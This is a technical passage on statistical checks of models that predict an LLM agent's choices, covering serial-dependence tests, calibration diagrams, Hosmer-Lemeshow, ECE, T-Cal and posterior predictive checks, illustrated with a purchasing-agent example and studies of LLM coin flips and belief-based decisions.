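If there is no autocorrelation, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so with 20 lags it should average 20 and exceed 31.4 only 5% of the time. For the purchasing data with the 40 purchases in one block, Q averages about 45, so the Ljung-Box test would usually reject the goal model, while the runs test usually would not. The analyst has to choose the number of lags in advance. One lag would do no better than the runs test, and several hundred would add mostly noise.

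The chi-square approximation is poor when the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as it was for X². Among 2,000 independent choices, each with a true probability of 0.995, about ten will be contrary choices, with Pearson residuals around −14. If two of these fall within 20 places of each other, the product of their residuals alone adds about 18 to Q. By my rough calculation, a nominal 5% test with 20 lags would reject this true model about one time in six.

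Fitted parameters also change the null distribution. The runs test already allows for one fitted probability, because its formulas take n₁ and n₂ as given. The standard correction for Q comes from time-series analysis, where the fitted model contains autocorrelation terms. Weisstein, in *Ljung-Box Test*, notes that analysts commonly reduce the degrees of freedom by the number of autoregressive and moving-average parameters they estimated. The test in the statistics language R subtracts nothing by default, according to R Documentation's *Box-Pierce and Ljung-Box Tests*, which leaves this correction to the user.

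For a goal model, the correction applies most naturally to terms for earlier choices, such as a bonus for the supplier the agent used last time. With one such term and five lags, the 5% cut-off drops from 11.1 to 9.5, so a Q of 10 fails only with the correction. Parameters that are not autoregressive, such as the weight on price, can also affect the test. Fitting a weight on price forces the residuals to balance between cheap and expensive items. If the analyst then sorts the purchases by price, even a true model's residuals will balance more evenly than independent ones would. The effect is negligible with three parameters and thousands of choices, but it grows as the number of parameters approaches the number of prompts. The parametric bootstrap accounts for this effect because it refits the model.

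### Choosing the order

The most obvious order is the order of collection. If every query has a fresh context, one answer can't influence the next, so a pattern over time can only come from a change in the LLM or the test set-up. The analyst might edit the prompt template halfway through or alternate the order of the options. The provider might replace the LLM, as with the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash that Allouah and colleagues tested. Van Koevering and Kleinberg list possible model updates among the limitations of their data from commercial services.

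The runs test is a poor way to detect such a change. Suppose an update after the first 1,000 purchases cuts the share of cheaper items from 95% to 83.4%, which leaves the overall rate at 89.2%. The expected number of runs falls from 386 to 373, or 1.6 standard deviations. Q with 20 lags averages nearly 70, far above the cut-off of 31.4, because a lasting change raises the autocorrelation at every lag. In a direct comparison, the two halves differ by more than eight standard errors. An analyst who knows the date of an update should compare the choices before and after it, and use the order tests only for unannounced changes.

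Time order is also hard to interpret if the analyst collects the data one supplier at a time. A cluster of errors could then come from the supplier or from something else that happened while its data were being collected. Sending the queries in random order separates the two explanations, and the analyst can still sort the results by supplier afterwards.

Sorting the data by an input variable before applying the runs test checks whether the model has the right functional form. Suppose the purchasing agent buys the cheaper item 99% of the time when the price gap is large and 79.4% of the time when it is small, with 1,000 purchases of each kind. The analyst's goal model, which gives every purchase a 0.892 probability of being the cheaper item, fits the total exactly. If the purchases are in random order, the expected number of runs is 386. If they are sorted by price gap, the purchases of the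 more expensive item fall mostly in one half of the list, and the expected number is 348, which is 4.5 standard deviations lower. A count that low would be evidence that the goal model should include the size of the gap.

Once the goal model includes the price gap, the sorted choices will cluster even if the model is exactly right, so the analyst has to use simulated run counts. It is simpler to repeat the queries. With 40 queries per prompt, the observed number of choices can be above or below the expected number, so the sign of the residual is informative again. Suppose the analyst sorts 50 prompts by price gap, and each has a Pearson residual of size 0.9. X² is then 40.5, an ordinary value for about 50 degrees of freedom. But if the residuals are positive for the 12 smallest gaps, negative for the next 25 and positive for the 13 largest, there are only 3 runs, when chance would give about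 26 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The predicted curve has the wrong shape, although no single prompt is far from it. The two tests complement each other because X² uses only the sizes of the residuals and the runs test uses only their signs.

Sorting by predicted probability is a good default when a goal model has many inputs, because it puts all situations on one scale. It can't be used in the purchasing example, where all 2,000 predictions are tied. When smaller groups of predictions are tied, the analyst should order the choices within each group randomly, since sorting them by outcome, even by accident, creates long runs.

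The analyst also has to choose the order before looking at the residuals. Any dataset will look patterned in some order, and sorting by the outcome always gives two runs. If the model is true, testing 20 unrelated orderings at the 0.05 level gives a 64% chance of at least one rejection. An analyst who wants to try many orderings can search on half the data and test the best one on the other half.

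### Dependence within one conversation

When an agent makes a series of choices in one conversation, its earlier choices are part of the input for each later one. Some dependence is therefore normal, and rejecting independence may mean only that the goal model should include the agent's history. The clearest measurements come from tasks that ask an LLM to produce a random sequence, because successive outcomes there should be independent.

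Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked Llama 3 for coin flips, either one per conversation or 20 in a single reply. When asked for one flip, it answered heads in all 660 trials at temperatures from 0 to 1. In the sequences of 20, it gave roughly equal numbers of heads and tails but switched between them too often. A goal model that gives each side a probability of 0.5 therefore fits the single flips badly. It gets the frequencies in the sequences about right but not the order of the flips.

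In one of their experiments, GPT-4 switched sides after 68% of its flips, compared with 50% for a fair coin and about 60% for people. A sequence of 20 flips would then have about 14 runs instead of 10.5. A single sequence of this length is too short for a reliable test, as the two GPT-4 answers above illustrate. Pooling the experiment's 100 sequences gives about 1,900 neighboring pairs, for which 68% is almost 16 standard errors away from 50%. The switch rate can also serve as the discrepancy statistic of a posterior predictive check, for example on an LLM in an inspection game, where an inspector and the inspected party both gain from being unpredictable.

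They also computed the correlation between the eighth flip and each of the seven before it. For GPT-4 and Gemma 2, the eighth flip had a strong negative correlation with the seventh and weaker correlations with earlier flips. Higher temperatures reduced these correlations but did not remove them.

Token probabilities can show dependence that neither the run count nor the lag-1 autocorrelation detects. Given one previous flip, Llama 3 assigned heads a probability of 0.49 after heads and 0.45 after tails, which looks almost independent. Given two previous flips, the probability of heads was 0.59 after heads then tails, but 0.16 after tails then heads. Llama 3 also began 638 of its 655 sequences with HTHH. Counting the runs in any one sequence can't detect this repetition, but comparing sequences from repeated queries can.

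The direction of the dependence varied with the output format. Llama 3 (8B) switched after 65% of its flips when there were spaces between the letters, but after only 38% when the prompt asked for one unbroken string, so it would show too many runs in the first format and too few in the second. GPT-4's rate also fell, but only to 60%. Wording mattered less than format. Van Koevering and Kleinberg described the task in eight ways, including dice rolls, random walks and assigning patients to a treatment or control group, and every LLM switched too often in every version. The rates were highest for assigning patients, up to 80% for Llama 3.1.

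The contrast between frequency and order is even sharper in random digits. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 digit sequences from GPT-3.5. Each digit made up between 9.9% and 10.3% of the total, so a model with equal probabilities describes the frequencies very well. But a digit followed an identical one in only 0.1% of neighboring pairs, compared with 10% expected by chance and 7.6% for people in an earlier study. The sequences averaged 308 digits, so under independence a typical one would contain about 31 repeats, with a standard deviation of about 5. GPT-3.5 averaged one repeat in every three sequences, so a single sequence is enough to reject independence.

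The LLMs in these two studies all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are not estimates for current systems. The tasks were also unusual because the prompts explicitly asked for random output. An LLM that makes ordinary choices in one conversation might repeat itself to stay consistent, which would produce too few runs instead of too many.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) measured serial dependence in the token entropies of ordinary text. Token entropy measures how widely an LLM spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Their method for detecting false answers assumes that the entropies within an answer are independent, so they checked this on 18,705 answers to short questions, from ten LLMs and eight datasets. The median lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.061, and 15.8% of the answers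 had an autocorrelation above 0.3 or below −0.3.

Positive autocorrelation means that each observation partly repeats the one before, so n observations contain less information than n independent ones. If the dependence fades geometrically with distance, the effective sample size is:

n_eff = n (1 − ρ₁) / (1 + ρ₁)

At the median autocorrelation of 0.061, the effective sample size n_eff is 89% of n. At an autocorrelation of 0.3 it is 54%, so nearly half of the information is lost.

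Villani and colleagues conclude that the dependence is mild and that it slightly reduces their test's power without raising its false alarm rate. The second conclusion is too optimistic, because treating dependent observations as independent also makes a test reject true hypotheses too often. For a test of an average at the nominal 0.05 level, the actual rate would be about 6.5% at an autocorrelation of 0.061 and 15% at 0.3. They also report that 80.5% of the answers have autocorrelations within ±1.96/√n, the usual limits for independent data, but about 95% would if the data were independent. For an answer of 20 tokens, the limits are ±0.44, so many short answers would pass even with considerable dependence.

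The autocorrelation of an agent's purchases could be much higher or lower than that of token entropies, but the correction works the same way. If the purchasing agent made all 2,000 purchases in one conversation and its residuals had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.3, those purchases would estimate the rate about as precisely as 1,080 independent ones. The standard error of the 89.2% rate would rise from 0.7 to about 0.95 percentage points, and an X² computed as if all 2,000 purchases were independent could reject a goal model whose average rates are right. It is safer to spread the purchases over many conversations and treat each conversation as one observation.

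## Calibration of predicted action probabilities

A goal model's errors can also depend on the probabilities it predicts. For example, it might overstate all high probabilities, so that actions it gives a 90% probability occur only 75% of the time. A goal model is calibrated if actions it gives a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it predicts.

In work on AI, "calibration" more often refers to a system's own confidence. If an LLM says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers to factual questions and 80 of them are right, its stated confidence is calibrated. A goal model is calibrated if an observer's predicted probabilities match how often the LLM makes each choice. One kind of calibration can be good while the other is bad. Suppose an LLM gives each patient in a group a 70% chance of kidney disease when only 20% of them have it, and recommends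 screening for 99% of the group. Its confidence is badly calibrated, but a goal model that predicts screening with a probability of 0.99 is well calibrated.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities. Drawing one for the purchasing agent requires predictions that vary, so we assume for now that the utility includes the size of the price gap and the predictions range from 0.5 to nearly 1. The analyst sorts the purchases into bins by predicted probability, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin, the analyst plots a point with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of purchases in which the agent bought the cheaper item on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal.

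How the points depart from the diagonal often suggests a cause. If the goal model's choice sensitivity is twice the true one, an item with a predicted 90% chance of selling sells 75% of the time, and one with a predicted 60% chance sells 55% of the time. The points therefore fall further below the diagonal as the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the estimated sensitivity is too low, the points in that range lie above the diagonal.

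When an agent chooses among more than two options, the analyst can treat each option as its own yes/no outcome. A shopping page with eight products gives eight predicted probabilities, each paired with whether the agent bought that product. These pairs aren't independent, because the agent buys at most one product.

A reliability diagram can change a lot with the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different. The 10-bin diagram had a sharp upward spike at a forecast of about 0.25, which came from a sparsely filled bin. There is no good reason to prefer one of these bin counts to the others.

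### Pooling adjacent violators

Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use the data to choose the bins. They assume only that the true frequency does not fall as the predicted probability rises, and they estimate it with the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. The algorithm sorts the choices by predicted probability and puts each in its own block. It then merges adjacent blocks whenever the first has a higher observed frequency than the second, recomputing the frequency each time, until no such pair remains.

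For example, take six purchases where the predicted probabilities of the agent buying the cheaper item are 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.93, and the outcomes are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, with 1 meaning it bought the cheaper item. The first outcome is higher than the second, which violates the ordering, so the two merge to their average of 0.5. This is still higher than the third outcome, so all three merge to 0.33. The fourth and fifth merge to 0.5 for the same reason, and the sixth stays at 1. The resulting values are the estimated frequencies.

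Each merged block works as a bin and appears in the diagram as a horizontal segment. For one set of Niamey forecasts, the algorithm produced a segment at 12.5% for forecasts between 17% and 38%, and another at 48.1% for those between 40% and 81%. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the result is both the least-squares and the maximum-likelihood estimate under the assumption of rising frequencies, and that the analyst has nothing to tune.

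Six purchases provide little evidence about calibration, and the diagram should show that uncertainty. Consistency bands show how far the curve would stray from the diagonal if the predictions were exactly right. To draw them, the analyst simulates each choice with its predicted probability, reruns the algorithm on the simulated choices, and repeats this many times. At each predicted probability, a 90% band covers the middle 90% of the simulated curves. Confidence bands instead surround the estimated curve and show where the true frequencies may lie.

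The bands apply to one predicted probability at a time, so even a calibrated model's curve will leave a 90% band somewhere more than 10% of the time. They also assume the choices are independent. If the analyst fitted the goal model to the same choices, they should refit it to each simulated dataset, as in the parametric bootstrap.

The assumption that observed frequencies rise with predicted probabilities is natural for a weather forecast, but a goal model may violate it, for example if the agent distrusts very large discounts. Suppose a goal model predicts 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 for three equally large groups of purchases, and the agent buys the cheaper item in 85%, 95% and 70% of them. The PAV algorithm merges all three groups into one segment at 83%. The diagram still shows a problem at 0.99, but with a gap of 16 points instead of 29. When there are enough repeat queries, plotting each group's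 raw frequency next to the PAV curve shows the full gap.

### Why bar charts fail for yes/no choices

A common way to compare a model with yes/no data is to plot its predicted counts over a bar chart of the two outcomes. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, call such charts "almost always useless". The charts show only the overall share of each outcome, which a model with one parameter can match exactly. In the purchasing example, the bars would show 1,784 cheaper and 216 more expensive items, and such a model would predict exactly those counts.

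In one example, models predict whether traps in an apartment will catch any cockroaches. One model gives every apartment the same probability, and another is a regression on the apartment's characteristics. Their bar charts look equally good. A binned reliability diagram shows that the constant model is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between apartments, while the regression is underconfident about apartments without cockroaches. A third model, which separately estimates the chance of catching none, stays within the consistency bands of the PAV diagram and makes a wider range of predictions.

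Säilynoja and colleagues recommend the PAV diagram over the binned one because the choice of bins can change the conclusion. Suorsa and Vehtari (2026), in *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence*, follow this advice and add that when one outcome is much rarer than the other, most predictions crowd into one corner of the diagram, so the analyst should also plot an enlarged version of that corner. This will often apply to AI systems, since capable LLMs tend to choose decisively and most predictions are close to 0 or 1.

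### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test turns a binned reliability diagram into a p-value. The analyst sorts the choices by predicted probability and divides them into G groups. If group g has n_g choices, an average predicted probability p̄_g and O_g occurrences of the action, the statistic is:

Ĉ = Σ_g (O_g − n_g p̄_g)² / (n_g p̄_g (1 − p̄_g))

This is Pearson's chi-square with cells formed by grouping predicted probabilities, so it works even if no prompt appears twice. The statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow found by simulation that, when a logistic regression is correct, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with G − 2 degrees of freedom. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) adds that every cell needs a large enough expected count. With ten groups there are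 8 degrees of freedom, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level when the statistic exceeds 15.5.

The test has G − 2 degrees of freedom when it uses the same choices the model was fitted to. On fresh choices, the appropriate number is about G, because the model was not fitted to them, and the 5% cut-off for ten groups is 18.3. A statistic of 17 would therefore reject the goal model on the fitted choices but not on fresh ones.

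The result of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test depends on how the predictions are grouped. According to *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022), users choose the groups, conventionally ten of equal size and less often ten intervals of equal width. Suppose a goal model predicts 0.85 for 200 purchases and 0.95 for another 200, and the agent buys the cheaper item 180 times in each set. If both sets fall into one group, the average prediction and the observed share are both 0.90, so the group contributes 0 to the statistic. In separate groups they contribute 14.4, because the model's prediction is 5 percentage points too low for the first set and 5 too high for the second.

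*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* replaces the arbitrary bins with the monotone regression used in the PAV diagram. It also replaces the p-value with an e-value, whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is calibrated. A calibrated model therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting an e-value above 20.

Tied predictions cause another difficulty. The original purchasing model predicts 0.892 for every purchase, so there is only one group, and G − 2 is −1. Software that splits ties by their position in the file would still produce ten groups, but the result would depend on how the analyst sorted the file. If the file were sorted by supplier, each group would contain five suppliers, and the test would usually detect the odd one, but it would usually miss it in a shuffled file.

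### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the size of the miscalibration. It is the average gap between the predicted probability and the frequency with which the action really occurs at that prediction. Since nobody knows the true frequencies, analysts estimate it from bins:

ECE = Σ_g (n_g / n) |O_g / n_g − p̄_g|

A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of 0, but its estimated ECE is almost always positive. Chance moves each bin's observed share above or below the prediction, and the absolute value counts both deviations as error. If a goal model is exactly right and all its predictions are close to 0.9, the estimated ECE averages about 1.7 percentage points with 2,000 choices in 10 equal bins, and about 5.1 points with 100 bins of 20 choices. The bias shrinks as the number of choices per bin grows, so comparing two AI systems by ECE is misleading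 if one has fewer observations. Wide bins can instead make the estimate too low, as in the example with predictions of 0.85 and 0.95, where the estimate is 0 with one bin and 5 points with two.

The upward bias is easier to remove from a version that squares the gaps. In a bin with n_g choices and raw residuals e₁, e₂ and so on, the squared average residual is:

(Σᵢ eᵢ / n_g)² = (Σᵢ eᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ eᵢeⱼ) / n_g²

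The first sum is positive even for a true model. The second contains the products of residuals from different choices, which average zero if the model is calibrated. Subtracting the first sum leaves a statistic that averages exactly zero under perfect calibration and is sometimes negative.

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without the correction, a miscalibrated model can have a smaller statistic on average than a calibrated one. In its example, the true probabilities lie further from 0.5 than the predicted ones. Outcomes with more extreme probabilities vary less, and this reduction in noise lowers the statistic by more than the miscalibration raises it.

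### What T-Cal can and can't detect

T-Cal uses this corrected statistic to test the null hypothesis that the model is perfectly calibrated against the alternative that its ECE is at least ε. The analyst finds the cut-off for rejection by simulating outcomes from the predicted probabilities. Lee and colleagues also give an adaptive version, which tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins per dimension and makes each test stricter to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

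The T-Cal calibration test is provably minimax optimal. Among tests that reject a calibrated model at most 5% of the time, a minimax test has the lowest worst-case probability of missing a model whose calibration error is at least ε. T-Cal's optimality concerns how the smallest reliably detectable error shrinks with more data, so T-Cal won't necessarily beat every other test on a given dataset.

For yes/no outcomes, the smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(4s+1)), where n is the number of choices and s measures how smooth the gap between true frequency and prediction is. If the gap can't change faster than some fixed slope, s is 1 and the rate is n^(−0.4). Detecting an error half as large then takes about 5.7 times as many choices, compared with 4 times when testing a single average. Testing the whole set of probabilities over K options is much harder, because the denominator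 of the exponent becomes 4s + K − 1. With eight products on a page and s = 1, halving the detectable error takes about 45 times as many choices.

Detecting miscalibration requires the true frequency to change somewhat smoothly with the prediction. Lee and colleagues prove that if the frequency can jump up and down arbitrarily fast, no test can reliably detect an average error of 0.1, however large the dataset. In the worst case, a test with a 5% false alarm rate rejects a model with that error no more than 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random. This is because every range of predictions in the data then includes some choices whose true frequency is above the prediction and some whose true frequency is below it, and their errors cancel.

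A goal model could have such a jagged curve because it reduces each situation to one predicted probability, so very different situations can have nearly equal predictions. Suppose the odd supplier's prices produce predictions of 0.891, 0.893 and 0.895, while an ordinary supplier's produce 0.890, 0.892 and 0.894. The true frequency would alternate between 0.5 and 0.9 as the prediction increased, and any bin wider than 0.001 would average the two.

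In tests on image classifiers, models with a smaller estimated ECE were generally more likely to pass T-Cal, but there were exceptions. For example, Lee and colleagues recalibrated two classifiers, ResNet 50 and VGG-19, with the same method and tested them on 8,000 images. ResNet 50 failed with an estimated ECE of 0.62%, while VGG-19 passed with 1.13%.

T-Cal applies to a goal model only if the analyst fits the model on different choices from those used in the test and the predictions are spread over a continuous range. If an analyst repeats each of 50 prompts 40 times, there are at most 50 distinct predictions, and it is simpler to compare each observed count with its binomial distribution.

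### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Part of a goal model's calibration on its own fitting data is automatic. Suppose the utility of each option is a weighted sum of features such as price and rating, with weights θₖ that already include the choice sensitivity. The log likelihood of T choices is:

ln L = Σₜ [Σₖ θₖ xₖ(chosen, t) − ln Σⱼ exp(Σₖ θₖ xₖ(j, t))]

Here xₖ(j, t) is feature k of option j in choice t. The derivative of the first term with respect to θₖ is the feature of the chosen option. The derivative of the logarithm is the average of that feature over all options, weighted by their softmax probabilities P(j, t). At the maximum, the total derivative is zero:

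Σₜ [xₖ(chosen, t) − Σⱼ P(j, t) xₖ(j, t)] = 0

When a logit model is fit by maximum likelihood, the score equation makes the predicted total of every feature in the utility, summed over all choices, equal the observed total. If price is a feature, the predicted total spending equals what the agent actually spent. If the utility has a term for products in the top row, as in the shopping model of Allouah and colleagues, the predicted number of top-row purchases equals the observed number. Because the fitting procedure guarantees this agreement, a table showing it is no evidence for the model.

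For a yes/no outcome y, the equation becomes Σₜ xₖ(t)(yₜ − pₜ) = 0. A constant term has x = 1 everywhere, so the residuals yₜ − pₜ sum to zero. This is why the fitted probability in the purchasing example equals the observed share of 0.892.

Because of the score equations, a yes/no logit model with a constant also passes a standard calibration test on the data used to fit it, even if the model is badly wrong. In this test, which goes back to the statistician David Cox, the analyst fits a new regression, logit P(y = 1) = γ₀ + γ₁ logit(p), and checks whether γ₀ is 0 and γ₁ is 1. These values hold if Σ(y − p) and Σ logit(p)(y − p) are both zero. The score equation for the constant makes the first sum zero. The second is zero because logit(p) is a weighted sum of the constant and the features, and the score equations make Σ x(y − p) zero for each feature x.

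Other kinds of error can still appear in the fitting data, such as frequencies that are too high at both ends of the diagram and too low in the middle. The guarantee is only approximate outside the logit family. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used has score equations that weight the residuals unequally. A prior on the parameters also shifts the totals. Testing on held-out choices avoids the problem for every kind of goal model.

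### Calibration within groups

Checking calibration on held-out choices doesn't reveal the odd supplier. The purchasing model gives the cheaper item a probability of 0.892 in every purchase, so its reliability diagram has one point, which lies exactly on the diagonal, and its ECE is zero. In a fresh set of 2,000 purchases from the same 50 suppliers, the expected share of cheaper items is again 0.892. The model is calibrated because calibration only requires the right frequency among all choices with the same prediction. Its prediction is still wrong for every supplier, since the true rate is 0.90 for 49 of them and 0.50 for the other.

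Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier score, which is the average squared residual, into parts that separate calibration from knowledge. The score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of a constant prediction at the overall rate, and discrimination is how much the recalibrated predictions improve on that score. The purchasing model has a miscalibration of 0, a discrimination of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.0963. A model that predicts each supplier's true rate has a discrimination of 0.0031. The improvement is tiny because the odd supplier accounts for only 2% of the purchases, so the error barely changes even a score that rewards discrimination.

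Checking calibration separately within groups of situations fixes this. For each supplier, the goal model predicts 35.7 choices of the cheaper item out of 40. The observed count is 36 for each ordinary supplier but 20 for the odd one, 8 standard deviations below the prediction. With 50 suppliers, a 5% test on each would produce two or three false alarms if the model were right, but a deviation this large would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple testing.

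Suorsa and Vehtari apply the same idea to cancer recurrence. They divide the years after surgery into intervals, predict whether the cancer returns in each one, and draw one PAV diagram per interval. An analyst of an AI agent could draw one per supplier, price band or prompt template, but each diagram needs enough data. Splitting 2,000 purchases into 50 suppliers and 10 bins would leave an average of 4 per cell, and even 40 purchases from one supplier give a standard error of 5 percentage points.

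If the goal model has a separate term for each supplier, the score equation makes its residuals sum to zero within every supplier on the fitting data. The analyst should therefore group by variables that the model leaves out, or use held-out choices.

The residual plot that Säilynoja and colleagues suggest would miss the odd supplier in the purchasing example. It shows residuals against an input variable after replacing each yes/no outcome with its PAV estimate, which removes the need for bins. That estimate depends only on the predicted probability, and here it is 0.892 for every purchase, so the plotted residual would be zero for all 50 suppliers. The observed share for each supplier has to be calculated from the raw outcomes.

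### Predicting an LLM's choices from an inferred belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested predicted action probabilities on held-out choices of nine LLMs. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome. They asked each LLM 16 questions about every case, three about how likely the event was and 13 that required a yes/no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the 13 decision questions included instructions framed as a probability threshold, as how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or as the payoffs of a bet.

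Their model assumes that all 16 answers reflect one number, the LLM's degree of belief z. For decision j, it predicts:

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

The slope βⱼ, which must be positive, acts as a choice sensitivity, and the two parameters together determine the belief at which the LLM is indifferent. The researchers fitted the parameters on one set of cases. For each held-out case, they then inferred the belief from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the answers to the likelihood questions. The agreement is therefore not a by-product of the score equation.

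For the most capable LLMs, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where random guessing scores 0.5) and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable LLMs scored much lower. Using two latent numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not noticeably improve the predictions, which supports the simple model.

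Neither concordance nor R² tests calibration. Halving every predicted log odds would leave the concordance unchanged, because the predictions would keep the same ranking. R² responds to calibration only weakly. For example, if an LLM says yes 90% of the time in half the cases and 10% of the time in the other half, a goal model with exactly these probabilities has an expected R² of 0.64. A model that predicts 99% and 1% has an expected R² of 0.61, even though the LLM gives the less likely answer ten times as often as this model predicts.

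The study's closest equivalent to a reliability diagram plots three LLMs' observed choice rates against their inferred beliefs. The weaker LLMs' rates rise slowly and noisily with belief, while the stronger ones come close to switching from no to yes at a threshold. Since the predicted probability is a function of the belief, adding the fitted curve to this plot would show how well the fitted model is calibrated.

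In the most demanding test, the model had to predict decisions in a framing or domain not seen during fitting. For the most capable LLMs, the ranking remained nearly perfect and the R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but predictions for weaker LLMs became much less accurate. The inferred thresholds help explain why. Smolin and Wilder gave the LLMs equivalent instructions in all three framings, so a threshold of 20%, for instance, matched a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three LLMs they plotted, came closest to the instructed thresholds in every framing. Weaker LLMs often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. A goal model with one threshold for all framings would predict too many accepted bets for these LLMs, and a reliability diagram that pools the framings could hide this error.

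The consistency bands assume independent choices, but answers that follow the same line of reasoning can be correlated. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 (12B) and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each line. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. With that much dependence, the 25 answers to a case contain about as much information as 8 independent ones. An analyst who samples several choices after the same reasoning should therefore simulate the bands with the same dependence, or draw a new line of reasoning for every choice.

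## Posterior predictive checks and the choice of statistic

Each check so far requires knowing how the statistic would be distributed if the goal model were true. Chi-square tables give this distribution for X², within limits, and simulation gives it for the consistency bands of a reliability diagram. A posterior predictive check extends the simulation to any statistic the analyst defines. It works like the parametric bootstrap, except that the analyst draws new parameters from the posterior for each replicated dataset, instead of using a single set of estimates, and doesn't refit the model.

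Irwin Guttman introduced the idea of posterior predictive checks in 1967, and Rubin's *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984) formally defined it. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended it to statistics that depend on the model's parameters as well as the data.

Their work grew out of a problem with degrees of freedom. Andrew Gelman was modeling brain scans, in which a ring of detectors counts gamma rays from a radioactive substance and the statistician reconstructs an image of where the substance is. For one dataset with 22,464 detector bins, X² was about 30,000. A true model would almost never give a value above 23,000, so the model had clearly failed. But an improved model might bring X² down to 22,000 or 20,000, and nobody could say whether that was good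 enough without knowing how many degrees of freedom to subtract for fitting a whole image that can't be negative anywhere. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman recalls that he got a comparison distribution by averaging over the posterior, and that his thesis advisor, Rubin, recognized this as the kind of check in Rubin's own 1984 paper. Goal models have the same problem when they include a strong prior or a parameter that can't go below zero, such as the penalty for a missed diagnosis.

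### The algorithm

1. Fit the goal model and take a few thousand draws of its parameters from the posterior.
2. For one draw, compute the predicted probabilities in every situation of the real dataset and simulate a choice in each. The result is a replicated dataset.
3. Compute the discrepancy statistic on the replicated dataset. If the statistic depends on the parameters, compute it on the real dataset too, using the same draw.
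4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the draws.
5. Find where the real value lies among the replicated ones, preferably on a plot.

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of draws in which the replicated dataset has a discrepancy at least as large as the real one:

p = P(D(yʳᵉᵖ, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ 1[D(yₛʳᵉᵖ, θₛ) ≥ D(y, θₛ)]

Here y is the real dataset, yʳᵉᵖ a replicated one, θ the parameters, D the discrepancy statistic and S the number of draws. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If D doesn't depend on θ, this is the ordinary p-value averaged over the posterior, as Gelman and colleagues show. A p-value near 1 is as much a warning as one near 0. For instance, the p-value would be near 1 if D were X² and most of an LLM's pairs split exactly five to five.

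In the purchasing example, the goal model has one parameter, the choice sensitivity. With a flat prior on the probability of buying the cheaper item, the posterior for that probability has a mean of 0.892 and a standard deviation of 0.007. Each draw from the posterior, such as 0.886 or 0.898, produces one replicated dataset of 2,000 simulated purchases. The number of cheaper items bought has a standard deviation of about 20 across these datasets. It would be 14 if every dataset used 0.892, so using only the best estimate understates the uncertainty in the model's predictions.

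A prior predictive check draws the parameters from the prior instead of the posterior, which shows what behavior the analyst assumed before seeing any data. According to *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a guide to the statistical programming language Stan, extreme values in this check help diagnose priors that are too strong, too weak or badly placed. The check can expose the problem Helzner had with his first prior.

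Gelman and colleagues speak of "assessment" rather than "testing". They care about how large the discrepancies are and whether the model is useful for its purpose, and they use the p-value only as a convenient way to locate the real dataset among the replicated ones.

### The statistic decides the result

Suppose the analyst of the purchasing agent uses the total number of cheaper items as the discrepancy statistic. The real total is 1,784, and 95% of replicated totals lie between about 1,745 and 1,821. The p-value is almost exactly 0.5, so the model appears to fit perfectly.

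Suppose the analyst uses the same draws but computes the lowest number of cheaper items at any one supplier. In about 98% of replicated datasets this number is between 28 and 33 out of 40, but in the real dataset it is 20. Fewer than one replicated dataset in ten million would have a value that low, so 4,000 draws will contain none, and the analyst should report a p-value below 1/4,000 rather than zero.

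The total can't reveal misfit, because the score equation makes the fitted model reproduce it. The lowest rate among suppliers is a more useful statistic, because the model isn't fitted to it and it is sensitive to violations of the model's assumption that the rate is the same whoever is selling.

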